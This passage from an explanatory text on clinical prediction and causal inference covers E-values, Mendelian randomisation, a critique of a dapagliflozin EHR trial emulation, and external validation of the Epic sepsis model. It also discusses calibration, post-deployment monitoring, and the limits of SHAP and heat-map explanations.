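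Agreement also varies by field. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, only 9 of 21 cancer emulations both matched the trial on statistical significance and gave an estimate within its 95% interval. All these comparisons concern a treatment's main result. Differences between subgroups are harder to estimate, so good agreement on the main result gives little reassurance about a subgroup.

### Negative control outcomes

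A *negative control outcome* is something the treatment cannot affect but the suspected confounder can. Researchers choose one in advance and repeat their analysis with it in place of the real outcome. If the treatment still seems to have an effect, something else must be producing the difference.

In 2006, Lisa Jackson and colleagues used this check on studies of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die during the flu season, but they were 61% less likely to die before it began, when the vaccine could hardly have helped. Healthier people had been more likely to get vaccinated.

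The check assumes that the treatment has no effect on the control outcome and that the same confounders affect both outcomes. Finding no difference in road accidents, for example, would be weak evidence against confounding by kidney disease. If the control outcome is rare, there may also be too few cases to detect a problem.

### The E-value

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result completely. If RR is the risk ratio, meaning the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other, the formula is:

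E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.8, this gives 1.8 + √(1.8 × 0.8) = 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0. The confounder would need a risk ratio of at least 3.0 with both the treatment and the outcome, after the adjustments the researchers had already made. If one link were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

The formula comes from a limit on how much bias a confounder can cause. A confounder whose risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome are a and b can multiply the observed risk ratio by at most ab / (a + b − 1). When a and b are both 3, this limit is 9 / 5 = 1.8.

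Researchers should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearer to 1. If the interval around 1.8 starts at 1.2, a confounder with risk ratios of about 1.7 could make the result non-significant. For risk ratios below 1, researchers first divide 1 by the ratio.

An E-value cannot show whether a confounder strong enough to explain the result exists, so readers still have to judge whether one is plausible. It also covers only unmeasured confounding, so a result caused by selection, bad coding or a wide search can have a very high E-value.

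### Genetic instruments

People inherit gene variants more or less at random from their parents, so a variant that changes a biological trait can act as a natural experiment. In *Mendelian randomisation*, researchers find variants that affect the trait and test whether people who carry them get a disease more or less often. They then divide each variant's effect on the disease by its effect on the trait to estimate the trait's effect on the disease.

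People with high levels of HDL, or "good" cholesterol, have fewer heart attacks. In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied about 116,000 people, some of whom carried a genetic variant that raises HDL. If HDL itself protected against heart attacks, carriers would have had about 13% less risk. Their risk was almost the same as other people's, so raising HDL probably does not prevent heart attacks.

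Mendelian randomisation assumes that the genetic variant changes the trait, shares no common cause with the disease, and affects the disease only through that trait. It can fail if a gene has several effects or if a variant is more common in an ancestral group that has more of the disease for other reasons. Volunteer bias can also distort its results. Chiolero cites a study in which reweighting UK Biobank substantially changed the results for social and behavioural traits. A lifelong genetic difference may also have a different effect from a drug that someone starts at 70.

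### Does dapagliflozin harm some heart failure patients?

The DAPA-HF trial tested dapagliflozin, originally a diabetes drug, in 4,744 people whose hearts pumped weakly. In the trial, 11.6% of those assigned to the drug died, compared with 13.9% of those assigned to placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.97).

Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) emulated this trial with Mayo Clinic records in *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*. They compared 149 people who took dapagliflozin with 8,865 who did not, and labelled the second group "placebo" although it had received no placebo. They trained a model to predict death from each patient's features and treatment, then used it to estimate each patient's risk with and without the drug. They used a decision tree to divide the patients by the difference between those two risks,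 then matched users with similar non-users and adjusted for remaining differences.

| Patients | Number on dapagliflozin | Hazard ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 149 | 1.68 | 0.83 to 3.41 |
| "Beneficial" group | 47 | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| "Harmful" group | 102 | 6.68 | 2.76 to 16.17 |

The emulation did not reproduce the trial's overall result. Its estimate of 1.68 points towards harm and lies far outside the trial's interval. The difference between 1.68 and the trial's 0.83 is 1.9 standard errors, which is narrowly small enough to be due to chance, but only because the emulation was so imprecise. Li and colleagues' methods section also states that DAPA-HF found no significant difference, which contradicts their introduction.

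The search could have produced the contrast between the two groups by itself. Li and colleagues used the patients' deaths and treatments to form the groups, then tested the groups in the same patients. They also turned the groups into simpler rules, and kept a "harmful" rule only if its hazard ratio was above 1 and its p-value was below 0.05. The rule they selected had a hazard ratio of 2.13 and a p-value of 0.048, but that p-value is not evidence of harm because they had selected for significance.

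The comparison between users and non-users is also unreliable. Follow-up for users began at their first dapagliflozin prescription, but follow-up for non-users began at their last standard heart failure prescription in an eligible period. Identifying the last prescription requires looking at later records. Non-users who died may have entered the study shortly before death, while survivors may have entered near the end of the records and been followed only briefly. The resulting bias could go in either direction.

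Doctors may also have prescribed dapagliflozin to sicker patients. The FDA did not approve it for heart failure until 2020, so earlier users would mostly have been people with diabetes. Adjustment can remove such differences only if the records are accurate, and these records contain obvious errors. All the patients supposedly had kidney function above the trial's minimum, yet 40% were coded as having severe kidney disease, which means kidney function below that minimum. In the "beneficial" group, severe kidney disease was associated with a 99.5% lower death rate, which is not believable.

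Missing deaths could add to the problem. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* found that unrecorded deaths made lung cancer patients in a records database appear to live longer than they did. If Mayo Clinic staff saw dapagliflozin users more regularly than non-users, they may have recorded a larger share of the users' deaths, which would make the drug look dangerous.

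The E-value makes the result look more robust than it is. If few patients died, the hazard ratio of 6.68 can reasonably be treated as a risk ratio, which gives an E-value of 12.8. No plausible confounder is that strong, but the calculation doesn't account for the search, the follow-up rules or the coding errors. For the simpler "harmful" rule, the interval starts at 1.008, and the E-value for that limit is only 1.1.

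Several analyses could separate these explanations.

| Possible explanation | Analysis that would test it |
|---|---|
| Chance and a wide search | Shuffle the drug labels among matched patients, repeat the whole search, and count how often it finds a hazard ratio of 6.68 or more |
| Sicker patients got the drug | Compare them with patients who started another heart failure drug in the same months, and use hospital admissions before treatment as a negative control |
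| Different starting points | Choose time zero by the same rule in both groups |
| Missing deaths | Link both groups to national death records |
| Faulty codes | Check the coded diagnoses against the full records of a sample of patients |

Li and colleagues call the subgroups "clinically actionable" but also say the subgroups need prospective evaluation and testing in other data. The best test would be to apply the unchanged rules to the patients in DAPA-HF, because random assignment deals with confounding.

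Published results from that trial already count against the "harmful" rule, which mainly selects patients who have atrial fibrillation and take a mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist, a common type of heart failure drug. In separate DAPA-HF analyses of these two features, dapagliflozin reduced the combined risk of worsening heart failure and cardiovascular death by about a quarter, whether or not patients had the feature. Those analyses did not test the combination in the rule, but they make a doubling of deaths unlikely. The emulation is not a good reason to withhold the drug from these patients.

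## Will the pattern hold in another hospital, population or year?

A rule that works in one hospital's records, such as the one for dapagliflozin, may not work elsewhere. *External validation* means testing a fixed model or rule on patients from other places, periods or populations. Models often do worse in these tests because they learned chance patterns in the original data or because the new data differ from the original data, which is called *dataset shift*.

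### Three kinds of dataset shift

A new hospital may treat a different mix of patients. In a town with both students and pensioners, a model that relies mainly on age will easily pick out who is likely to die. It will do much worse in a nursing home, where everyone is old, even if its risk estimate for each person is still correct.

The disease may also be more or less common in the new hospital. This changes the share of the model's warnings that are right, even if the disease looks the same in both places.

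Finally, the relation between the inputs and the outcome may differ. Doctors often order a lactate blood test because they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. The order itself therefore helps predict sepsis. If a hospital starts running the test on every emergency department patient, the order no longer predicts anything, and a model that relies on it will give wrong estimates.

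Hospitals often differ in all three ways at once, but it helps to separate them because they need different repairs.

### The same test where the disease is rarer

Suppose a test correctly identifies 80% of ill people (its sensitivity) and 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 20% are ill | Hospital where 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
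| Ill patients who test positive | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Healthy patients who test positive | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The last row is the *positive predictive value*. If p is the share of patients who are ill, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

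Predicted risks have the same problem. If a model from the first hospital correctly gives a patient there a 30% risk, an identical patient at the second hospital has a risk of about 3.4%. To convert the first risk to the second, researchers multiply the patient's odds by the odds of illness at the second hospital divided by the odds at the first. This works only if ill patients have the same mix of characteristics at both hospitals, and healthy patients do too.

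### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, but doctors can easily miss the signs. In 2018, Epic Systems, a leading US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic developed the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

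In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation. They applied the model to about 38,500 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the results at the hospital's alert threshold:

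- The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.
- It produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.
- It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, which was 7% of all those with sepsis.

The drop in AUC reflects both dataset shift and a change in how the researchers defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had counted cases billed as sepsis and treated the moment a clinician intervened as the onset. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that US health agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and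 not the one that matters to patients.

The timing of the predictions was a serious weakness. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, which is a form of leakage because doctors prescribe them when they already suspect an infection. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a second study at the university, of 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate mainly when the researchers counted predictions made after tests or treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUC in that study fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when it covered only predictions made before treatment.

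Epic replied to the 2021 study that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said they had chosen a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that the model would probably have caught 183 people whom staff might otherwise have missed. But with a higher threshold, the model would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Finding the 183 patients would have been a real benefit, although staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients for each one found.

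### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Three evaluations appeared in the first half of 2026.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it to its own patients. The first version ran in the background, so the researchers could compare the two versions directly. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the unadjusted version in 31,951 encounters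 at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston.

The table shows the results at alert thresholds that detect about 60% of sepsis cases.

| Version | Where | AUC | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Four health systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 7 to 14% |
| Second, adjusted locally | The same four systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13 to 26% |
| Second, trained locally | Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 20% |
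| Second, unadjusted | Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 14.5% |

The second version is clearly better, and it keeps most of its accuracy when researchers count only predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis. But 74% to 87% of the patients it flags do not have sepsis. The figures from the four systems also leave out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. This excluded 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

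The AUCs in the table are based on each patient's highest score, which doctors cannot know in advance. So Tuttle and colleagues also checked, hour by hour, whether patients with high recent scores developed sepsis in the next eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct warning. The other two teams also counted every prediction and got AUCs of roughly 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within the next 4 to 12 hours. Their AUCs may be higher because their models were trained locally or because Tuttle and colleagues averaged hour by hour.

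The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same patients and scores. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. The definition with the highest AUC had the fewest cases, so fewer alerts were correct under it than under the definition used to train the model.

In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

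### How to carry out an external validation

1. *Lock the model.* Researchers fix every step in advance, as the Institute of Medicine recommended for molecular tests. If a hospital retrains the model, it has a new model that needs its own test. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on patients from early 2023, then left it unchanged and tested it on patients from 2024. That was a test in another year, but not in another place.
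2. *Choose sites that differ.* A second university hospital in the same city may be too similar to reveal much. Wong and colleagues included specialist centres, community hospitals and a hospital that mainly serves poorer patients.
3. *Calculate the sample needed.* The number of cases usually matters more than the number of patients.
4. *Measure discrimination and calibration.* Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk, which the AUC measures. Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur.
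5. *Repeat the measurements in subgroups.* At Tufts, the AUC was 0.86 for patients aged 34 to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis would have triggered an alert.

Researchers with data from several hospitals can also use cross-validation, leaving out one whole hospital at a time to test the model on. With five hospitals, the spread of the five results gives an idea of how the model might do at a sixth. This estimate may be too optimistic if the five hospitals use the same software and record diagnoses in the same way.

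### Calibration and sample size

A model can rank patients perfectly and still give wrong risks. If someone halves all its predictions, the AUC stays the same, but patients with a true risk of 20% are now given a risk of 10%.

The simplest check divides the number of cases observed by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 0.5 means that the predictions were twice as high as they should have been. A second check fits this equation to the new patients:

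Log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. If b is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, which often happens when a model has learned chance patterns. For example, if a is 0 and b is 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have a true risk of 25%.

The Epic score runs from 0 to 100 but is not a percentage risk. Dutta and colleagues found that even among patients with very high scores, fewer than half had sepsis, so a doctor who reads a score of 60 as a 60% risk would badly overestimate the danger.

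To plan the sample, researchers decide how precise each measure should be. For the ratio of observed to predicted cases, the number of patients needed is:

n = (1 − p) / (p × SE²)

Here p is the expected share of patients with the disease, and SE is the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm. Suppose the true ratio is 1 and researchers want a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 1.25, which requires an SE of 0.114. They need about 310 patients if 20% have the disease, but about 3,800 if 2% do. They do similar calculations for the other measures and use the largest sample size.

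Even a huge study can have too few cases in a subgroup. Dutta and colleagues' data included 1,397 obstetric admissions, with only one sepsis case under each of two definitions. The AUC was 0.04 under one definition and 0.80 under the other, and doctors can't learn anything useful about obstetric patients from either figure.

### Why one external test does not settle the matter

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the first sepsis model from 11 sites. The average AUC was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. The range for a single new hospital is wider than this interval for the average, and a rough calculation from the 11 results suggests that its AUC could be from about 0.5 to 0.8.

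Nine of the sites came from a single study, and their AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. If researchers had tested the model at only one of these hospitals, it could have looked anywhere from almost worthless to moderately useful. The two hospitals with the lowest AUCs also had the most sepsis, at about 12% of patients. A higher disease rate does not lower the AUC by itself, so the patients or their care must have differed in other ways. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Such patients often have abnormal test results and vital signs without having sepsis, which makes them harder to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

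The second version shows a similar pattern within one hospital group. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* quotes Epic as saying that the studies in the review mostly tested its first-generation models. That is a fair point about the average of 0.65, but hospitals still need to test the newer version locally. To detect 60% of sepsis cases with the newer version, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases at Emory's threshold.

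### How using a model changes the data

A model that prompts effective treatment can make its own predictions look wrong. Suppose it correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of sepsis, and doctors respond with early treatment that halves the risk. Only 20% of the group now develop sepsis, so the model appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital adjusts the model to predict 20% and sends alerts only for risks above 30%, doctors will stop treating these patients early and the risk will return to 40%.

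Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture, such as a blood culture, and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, so a doubtful case can end up recorded as sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and their hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one, so the effect was probably small. They add that the problem has no standard solution.

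A hospital can partly solve this problem by first recording the model's scores without showing them to staff. The studies at Mass General Brigham and Tufts did this, and their AUCs were within the range that Wong and colleagues found. Once the model is in use, a hospital could withhold alerts for a small random sample of patients to see what happens without them, but this is hard to justify if the alerts are known to help.

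### How rarely researchers do this

*Alzheimer's disease digital biomarkers multidimensional landscape and AI model scoping review* (2025) covered 86 AI models that use signals such as speech, eye movements and walking. The models' average AUC was 0.887 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.821 for mild cognitive impairment. But only two studies included external validation and three checked calibration, according to the review's abstract. The high averages are therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform in another clinic.

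Models that have reached clinical practice have a better record of external validation, though not a good one. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a 2025 systematic review, found that 15 models (27%) had been externally validated, only two of them prospectively, meaning on new patients followed forward in time. The average AUC was 0.814 in development and 0.772 in external validation. The usual loss of accuracy may be larger, because the second average covers only the externally validated models, and developers may be more willing to test their better ones.

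### Disease signatures that reappeared in three biobanks

Sarah Urbut and colleagues described a more encouraging example in *A Bayesian framework for longitudinal EHR and genetic discovery* (*Nature*, 2026). Their model, ALADYNOULLI, identifies "signatures", patterns of diseases that tend to occur together or follow one another as people age. It represents each patient as a mixture of signatures and updates its predictions with each new diagnosis.

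Mass General Brigham's *A New Model Reveals Hidden Disease Signatures and Predicts Health Outcomes* describes a model that reduced 348 diseases to 21 signatures. The signatures were highly similar in three separate biobanks, together covering more than 683,000 people with up to 52 years of follow-up. Chance or one hospital's billing habits would be very unlikely to produce such similar signatures in all three. This consistency is much stronger evidence of a real pattern than illness clusters that vary from study to study.

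Finding the signatures again in other data doesn't prove that every one reflects a biological process. Doctors everywhere test people with diabetes for kidney disease, so shared medical practice could also produce a pattern that reappears. The signatures matched known genetic associations, which supports a biological explanation, but the model used genetic risk as an input, so some agreement was likely.

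The signatures also predict disease. Dana-Farber Cancer Institute's *Clinical Risk-Assessment Model Predicts Future Diseases Based on Existing Patient Data* reports that the model predicted heart disease over ten years more accurately than three established risk scores. The researchers hope to move it towards clinical use. Before then, a hospital would need to test a fixed version of the model on its own patients and check that the predicted risks match the observed rates of disease, especially because people who join biobanks differ from other patients.

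### Monitoring a model after a hospital adopts it

A model that passes every test can still fail later, when a laboratory changes its equipment or a new disease arrives. Hospitals should track four things:

- *Inputs:* how often each measurement is missing, and whether its average or units have changed.
- *Scores and alerts:* how many patients the model flags, in total and in each department.
- *Outcomes:* the disease rate, discrimination and calibration, overall and by subgroup.
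- *Staff responses:* how often an alert leads to a test or treatment, and how often staff ignore it.

Inputs and alerts can reveal a fault within days, whereas outcomes may take months. Suppose a model normally flags 100 of 2,000 patients a week, or 5%. Chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of about 10, so 130 alerts in one week would justify an investigation. The limits that trigger an investigation need to be wide because monitoring involves multiple comparisons. A hospital that tracked 20 independent measures each week and investigated every result with a p-value below 0.05 would have about one false alarm a week. With limits of three standard deviations, it would have about one every 18 weeks.

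Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their study and found no decline, but the study lasted less than six months. Sudden changes are often easier to spot than gradual ones. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the first Epic sepsis model because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the model was producing false alerts.

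The right response depends on what has changed.

| What monitoring shows | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An input is missing or its units have changed | A fault in the data feed | Pause the model and repair the feed |
| Ranking is still good, but all risks are too high or too low | A change in the disease rate | Recalibrate by changing a in the calibration equation |
| Ranking is still good, but risks are too extreme | A different mix of patients, or chance patterns in the original data | Recalibrate by changing both a and b |
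| Ranking has become worse | A changed relation between inputs and outcome, or patients who are more alike | Find the cause, then retrain and validate again if the relation has changed |

Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because it estimates only one or two numbers. It keeps patients in the same order of risk, so it cannot fix poor ranking. Before recalibrating, the hospital should check whether the predicted risks look too high only because staff are acting on the alerts and preventing illness. Regulators may need to approve the change, unless they have already approved a plan for it.

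A hospital should decide in advance which results would make it withdraw a model, because staff who rely on it may be reluctant to give it up. Reasons to withdraw include a fault that nobody can repair quickly, serious errors in one group of patients, and alerts that arrive only after doctors have begun treatment.

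## Can an explanation of the model replace validation?

Testing a model on new patients takes time, and even a good result leaves doctors unsure what an opaque model's predictions depend on. Developers therefore often publish an explanation, such as a list of the most important inputs or a scan with the important areas coloured in. These explanations can help people find errors, but they describe how the model behaves and do not show that it is right about the disease.

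### How SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced a popular method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP divides the credit using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among the players.

Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of a heart attack on average, but 30% for a man who smokes and has high blood pressure. SHAP divides the extra 20 percentage points between the two inputs.

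1. The software runs the model with the man's own blood pressure and the smoking habits of a sample of other patients. The average prediction is 16%.
2. It then uses his own smoking habit and other patients' blood pressures. The average is 18%.
3. It adds the two inputs in both possible orders. If blood pressure comes first, it adds 6 points and smoking adds 14. If smoking comes first, it adds 8 points and blood pressure adds 12.
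4. It averages the two orders, which gives 9 points to blood pressure and 11 to smoking.

The 9 points do not mean that lowering the man's blood pressure would cut his risk by 9 points. In the pneumonia records, patients with asthma survived more often because they got intensive care. SHAP could correctly show that asthma lowered the model's predicted risk, but it would be dangerous to conclude that asthma protects patients with pneumonia.

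### How two inputs can trade places

Suppose three models predict the risk of a disease from two blood proteins, A and B, that always rise and fall together by the same amount. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. The table shows the results for a patient whose A and B are both 2 units above average.

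| Model (A and B in units above average) | Predicted risk | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 4A | 18% | 8 | 0 |
| 10 + 4B | 18% | 0 | 8 |
| 10 + 2A + 2B | 18% | 4 | 4 |

The three models make the same prediction for every patient, so no test of accuracy can distinguish between them. If only A causes the disease, a company that trusted the second model's explanation would develop a drug against the wrong protein.

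The credit also depends on how researchers calculate it. The usual method fills in missing values from any patient, even if the resulting combination could not occur in a real person. An alternative accounts for correlations, so a high A implies a high B, and it would give each protein 4 points in all three models. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared the two methods on a model that predicted death within five years for 25,535 NHANES participants. The model did not use body mass index, so the usual method gave it no credit. The alternative gave it some because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use.

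Chen and colleagues recommend using the usual method to explain a model and the alternative to explore biology. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Both methods ranked those 40 genes better than chance, and the alternative did better. Researchers can therefore use attribution to choose which genes to study next, but not to confirm that those genes matter.

### What a heat map shows

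A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected a prediction. *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* produces heat maps for lung cancer screening by masking one region of a scan at a time and recording how much the cancer score changes. Grad-CAM, a common alternative, estimates each area's effect on the score from the network's internal calculations, and shows only roughly where the influential areas are.

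A heat map shows which parts of an image the model used, but not what it detected there. A bright patch over a lung could reflect pneumonia or the contrast settings of the X-ray machine. In *PulmoX-Net*, a paper on a chest X-ray model, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from correct predictions. In 93, the bright areas were at least partly over the lungs or chest, but nine showed visible signs that the model had used an artefact.

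### How stable are explanations of health data?

Many models can fit the same data equally well, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) points out that SHAP measures an input's importance only for the model it is applied to.

Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue in TCGA. The models differed in which patients they were trained on and in the penalty for large weights, which researchers choose. Average accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points between models with strong and weak penalties. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 data splits with strong penalties and in none with weak ones. Another gene, CCK, was among the top 50 in 2 splits with strong penalties and 87 with weak ones.

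Averaging many explanations did not solve the problem. Bensmail rebuilt a published biomarker analysis and repeated it on 20 resamples of the patients. No single model contained more than 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene on the list appeared in all 20 models.

*Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) warns that researchers can choose among equally accurate models until they find one that supports the story they prefer. Unlike ordinary p-hacking, this need not change the reported accuracy.

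Explanations can also change when the model and patient stay the same, because most SHAP software uses random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) repeated the calculation five times on several datasets, including one of 392 people used to predict diabetes. With one type of neural network, the top input for a person in the diabetes data kept its place in about 96% of runs. But the top three inputs often changed, and in 30% of comparisons between runs they differed by more than a benchmark based on randomly disturbed rankings. On a larger set of credit records, the top input kept its place only 70% of the time.

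Different explanation methods may also give conflicting results. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared three methods and found that the highest correlation between any two of their rankings was 0.11. By contrast, *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* found that SHAP and another method, LIME, gave the same top three inputs. Strong predictors probably produce more consistent explanations than weak or overlapping ones.

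A stable explanation can still be wrong about the disease. *Enhancing SHAP Explainability for Diagnostic and Prognostic ML Models in Alzheimer Disease* (2026) found consistent feature rankings across several tasks, but cautioned that the rankings may reflect how clinics collect data rather than what matters clinically.

### When an explanation exposes an error

An implausible top input is a good reason to investigate, as the crustacean virus in the adrenal cancer model showed. Heat maps have revealed similar problems in X-ray models.

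In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained neural networks the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 X-rays from people with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 others came from one US hospital. The networks did well on held-out images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

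Heat maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. These markers looked different in the two image sources. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the markers affected the model's predictions by swapping them between images. Adding a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and swapping markers changed predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

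Explanations can also reveal errors that external validation misses. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, such as differences in how patients were positioned, worked in both datasets. A model could therefore pass a test at another hospital partly because that hospital's data have the same flaw.

### Should doctors use only models they can read?

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one would make the original model unnecessary. She recommends models that people can read directly, which she says are often just as accurate.

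A simple model is sometimes the best choice. *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes*, a 2026 study, compared several models and selected logistic regression as the best. People can also correct mistakes in a readable model, as the team that found the asthma rule could. It makes sense to try a simple model first and to use an opaque one only if it is clearly more accurate on held-out patients.

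However, people can read a model and still be misled by it. All of Bensmail's gene models were logistic regressions. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, including logistic regression on features extracted from the X-rays, but these did no better at new hospitals.

The philosopher Alex John London made the opposite case in 2019, arguing that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not discover how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still disagree about how it works. A convincing mechanism can also be wrong, as with the idea that raising HDL cholesterol would prevent heart attacks.

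The comparison with drugs supports judging models by results, but it is limited because a model's inputs change with local equipment, coding and habits, whereas an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital. Knowing what a model relies on helps people predict where it might fail, so explanations are useful even for a model that has tested well.

### Do explanations reveal errors that nobody suspects?

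In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained faulty models. In one case, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so that a model learned to estimate bone age from the tag. They used stripes and blurred backgrounds in the same way. Explanations could reveal a visible artefact when researchers knew what to look for, but they were unreliable when the artefact was unknown or hard to see. Some also wrongly suggested that a model used the artefact when it did not.

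The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model for use. The task was recognising dog breeds, so the results may not carry over fully to medicine. None of the three types of explanation helped people who had not been warned about possible artefacts. Among those who had been warned, only one type helped, and only when the artefact was visible. That type tests whether a model uses a feature that the user names.

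These results are compatible with the COVID-19 study. DeGrave and colleagues knew that the two groups of X-rays came from different places, so they had good reason to suspect markings and positioning.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods may do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying an artefact. They do not always fail, but nobody can assume that they work. Repeatedly changing the model's inputs and recording its predictions can be more reliable.

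### Can doctors use explanations to catch a biased model?

In a randomised experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The participants saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. Half also saw heat maps.

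The biased models had obvious faults. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased toward predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

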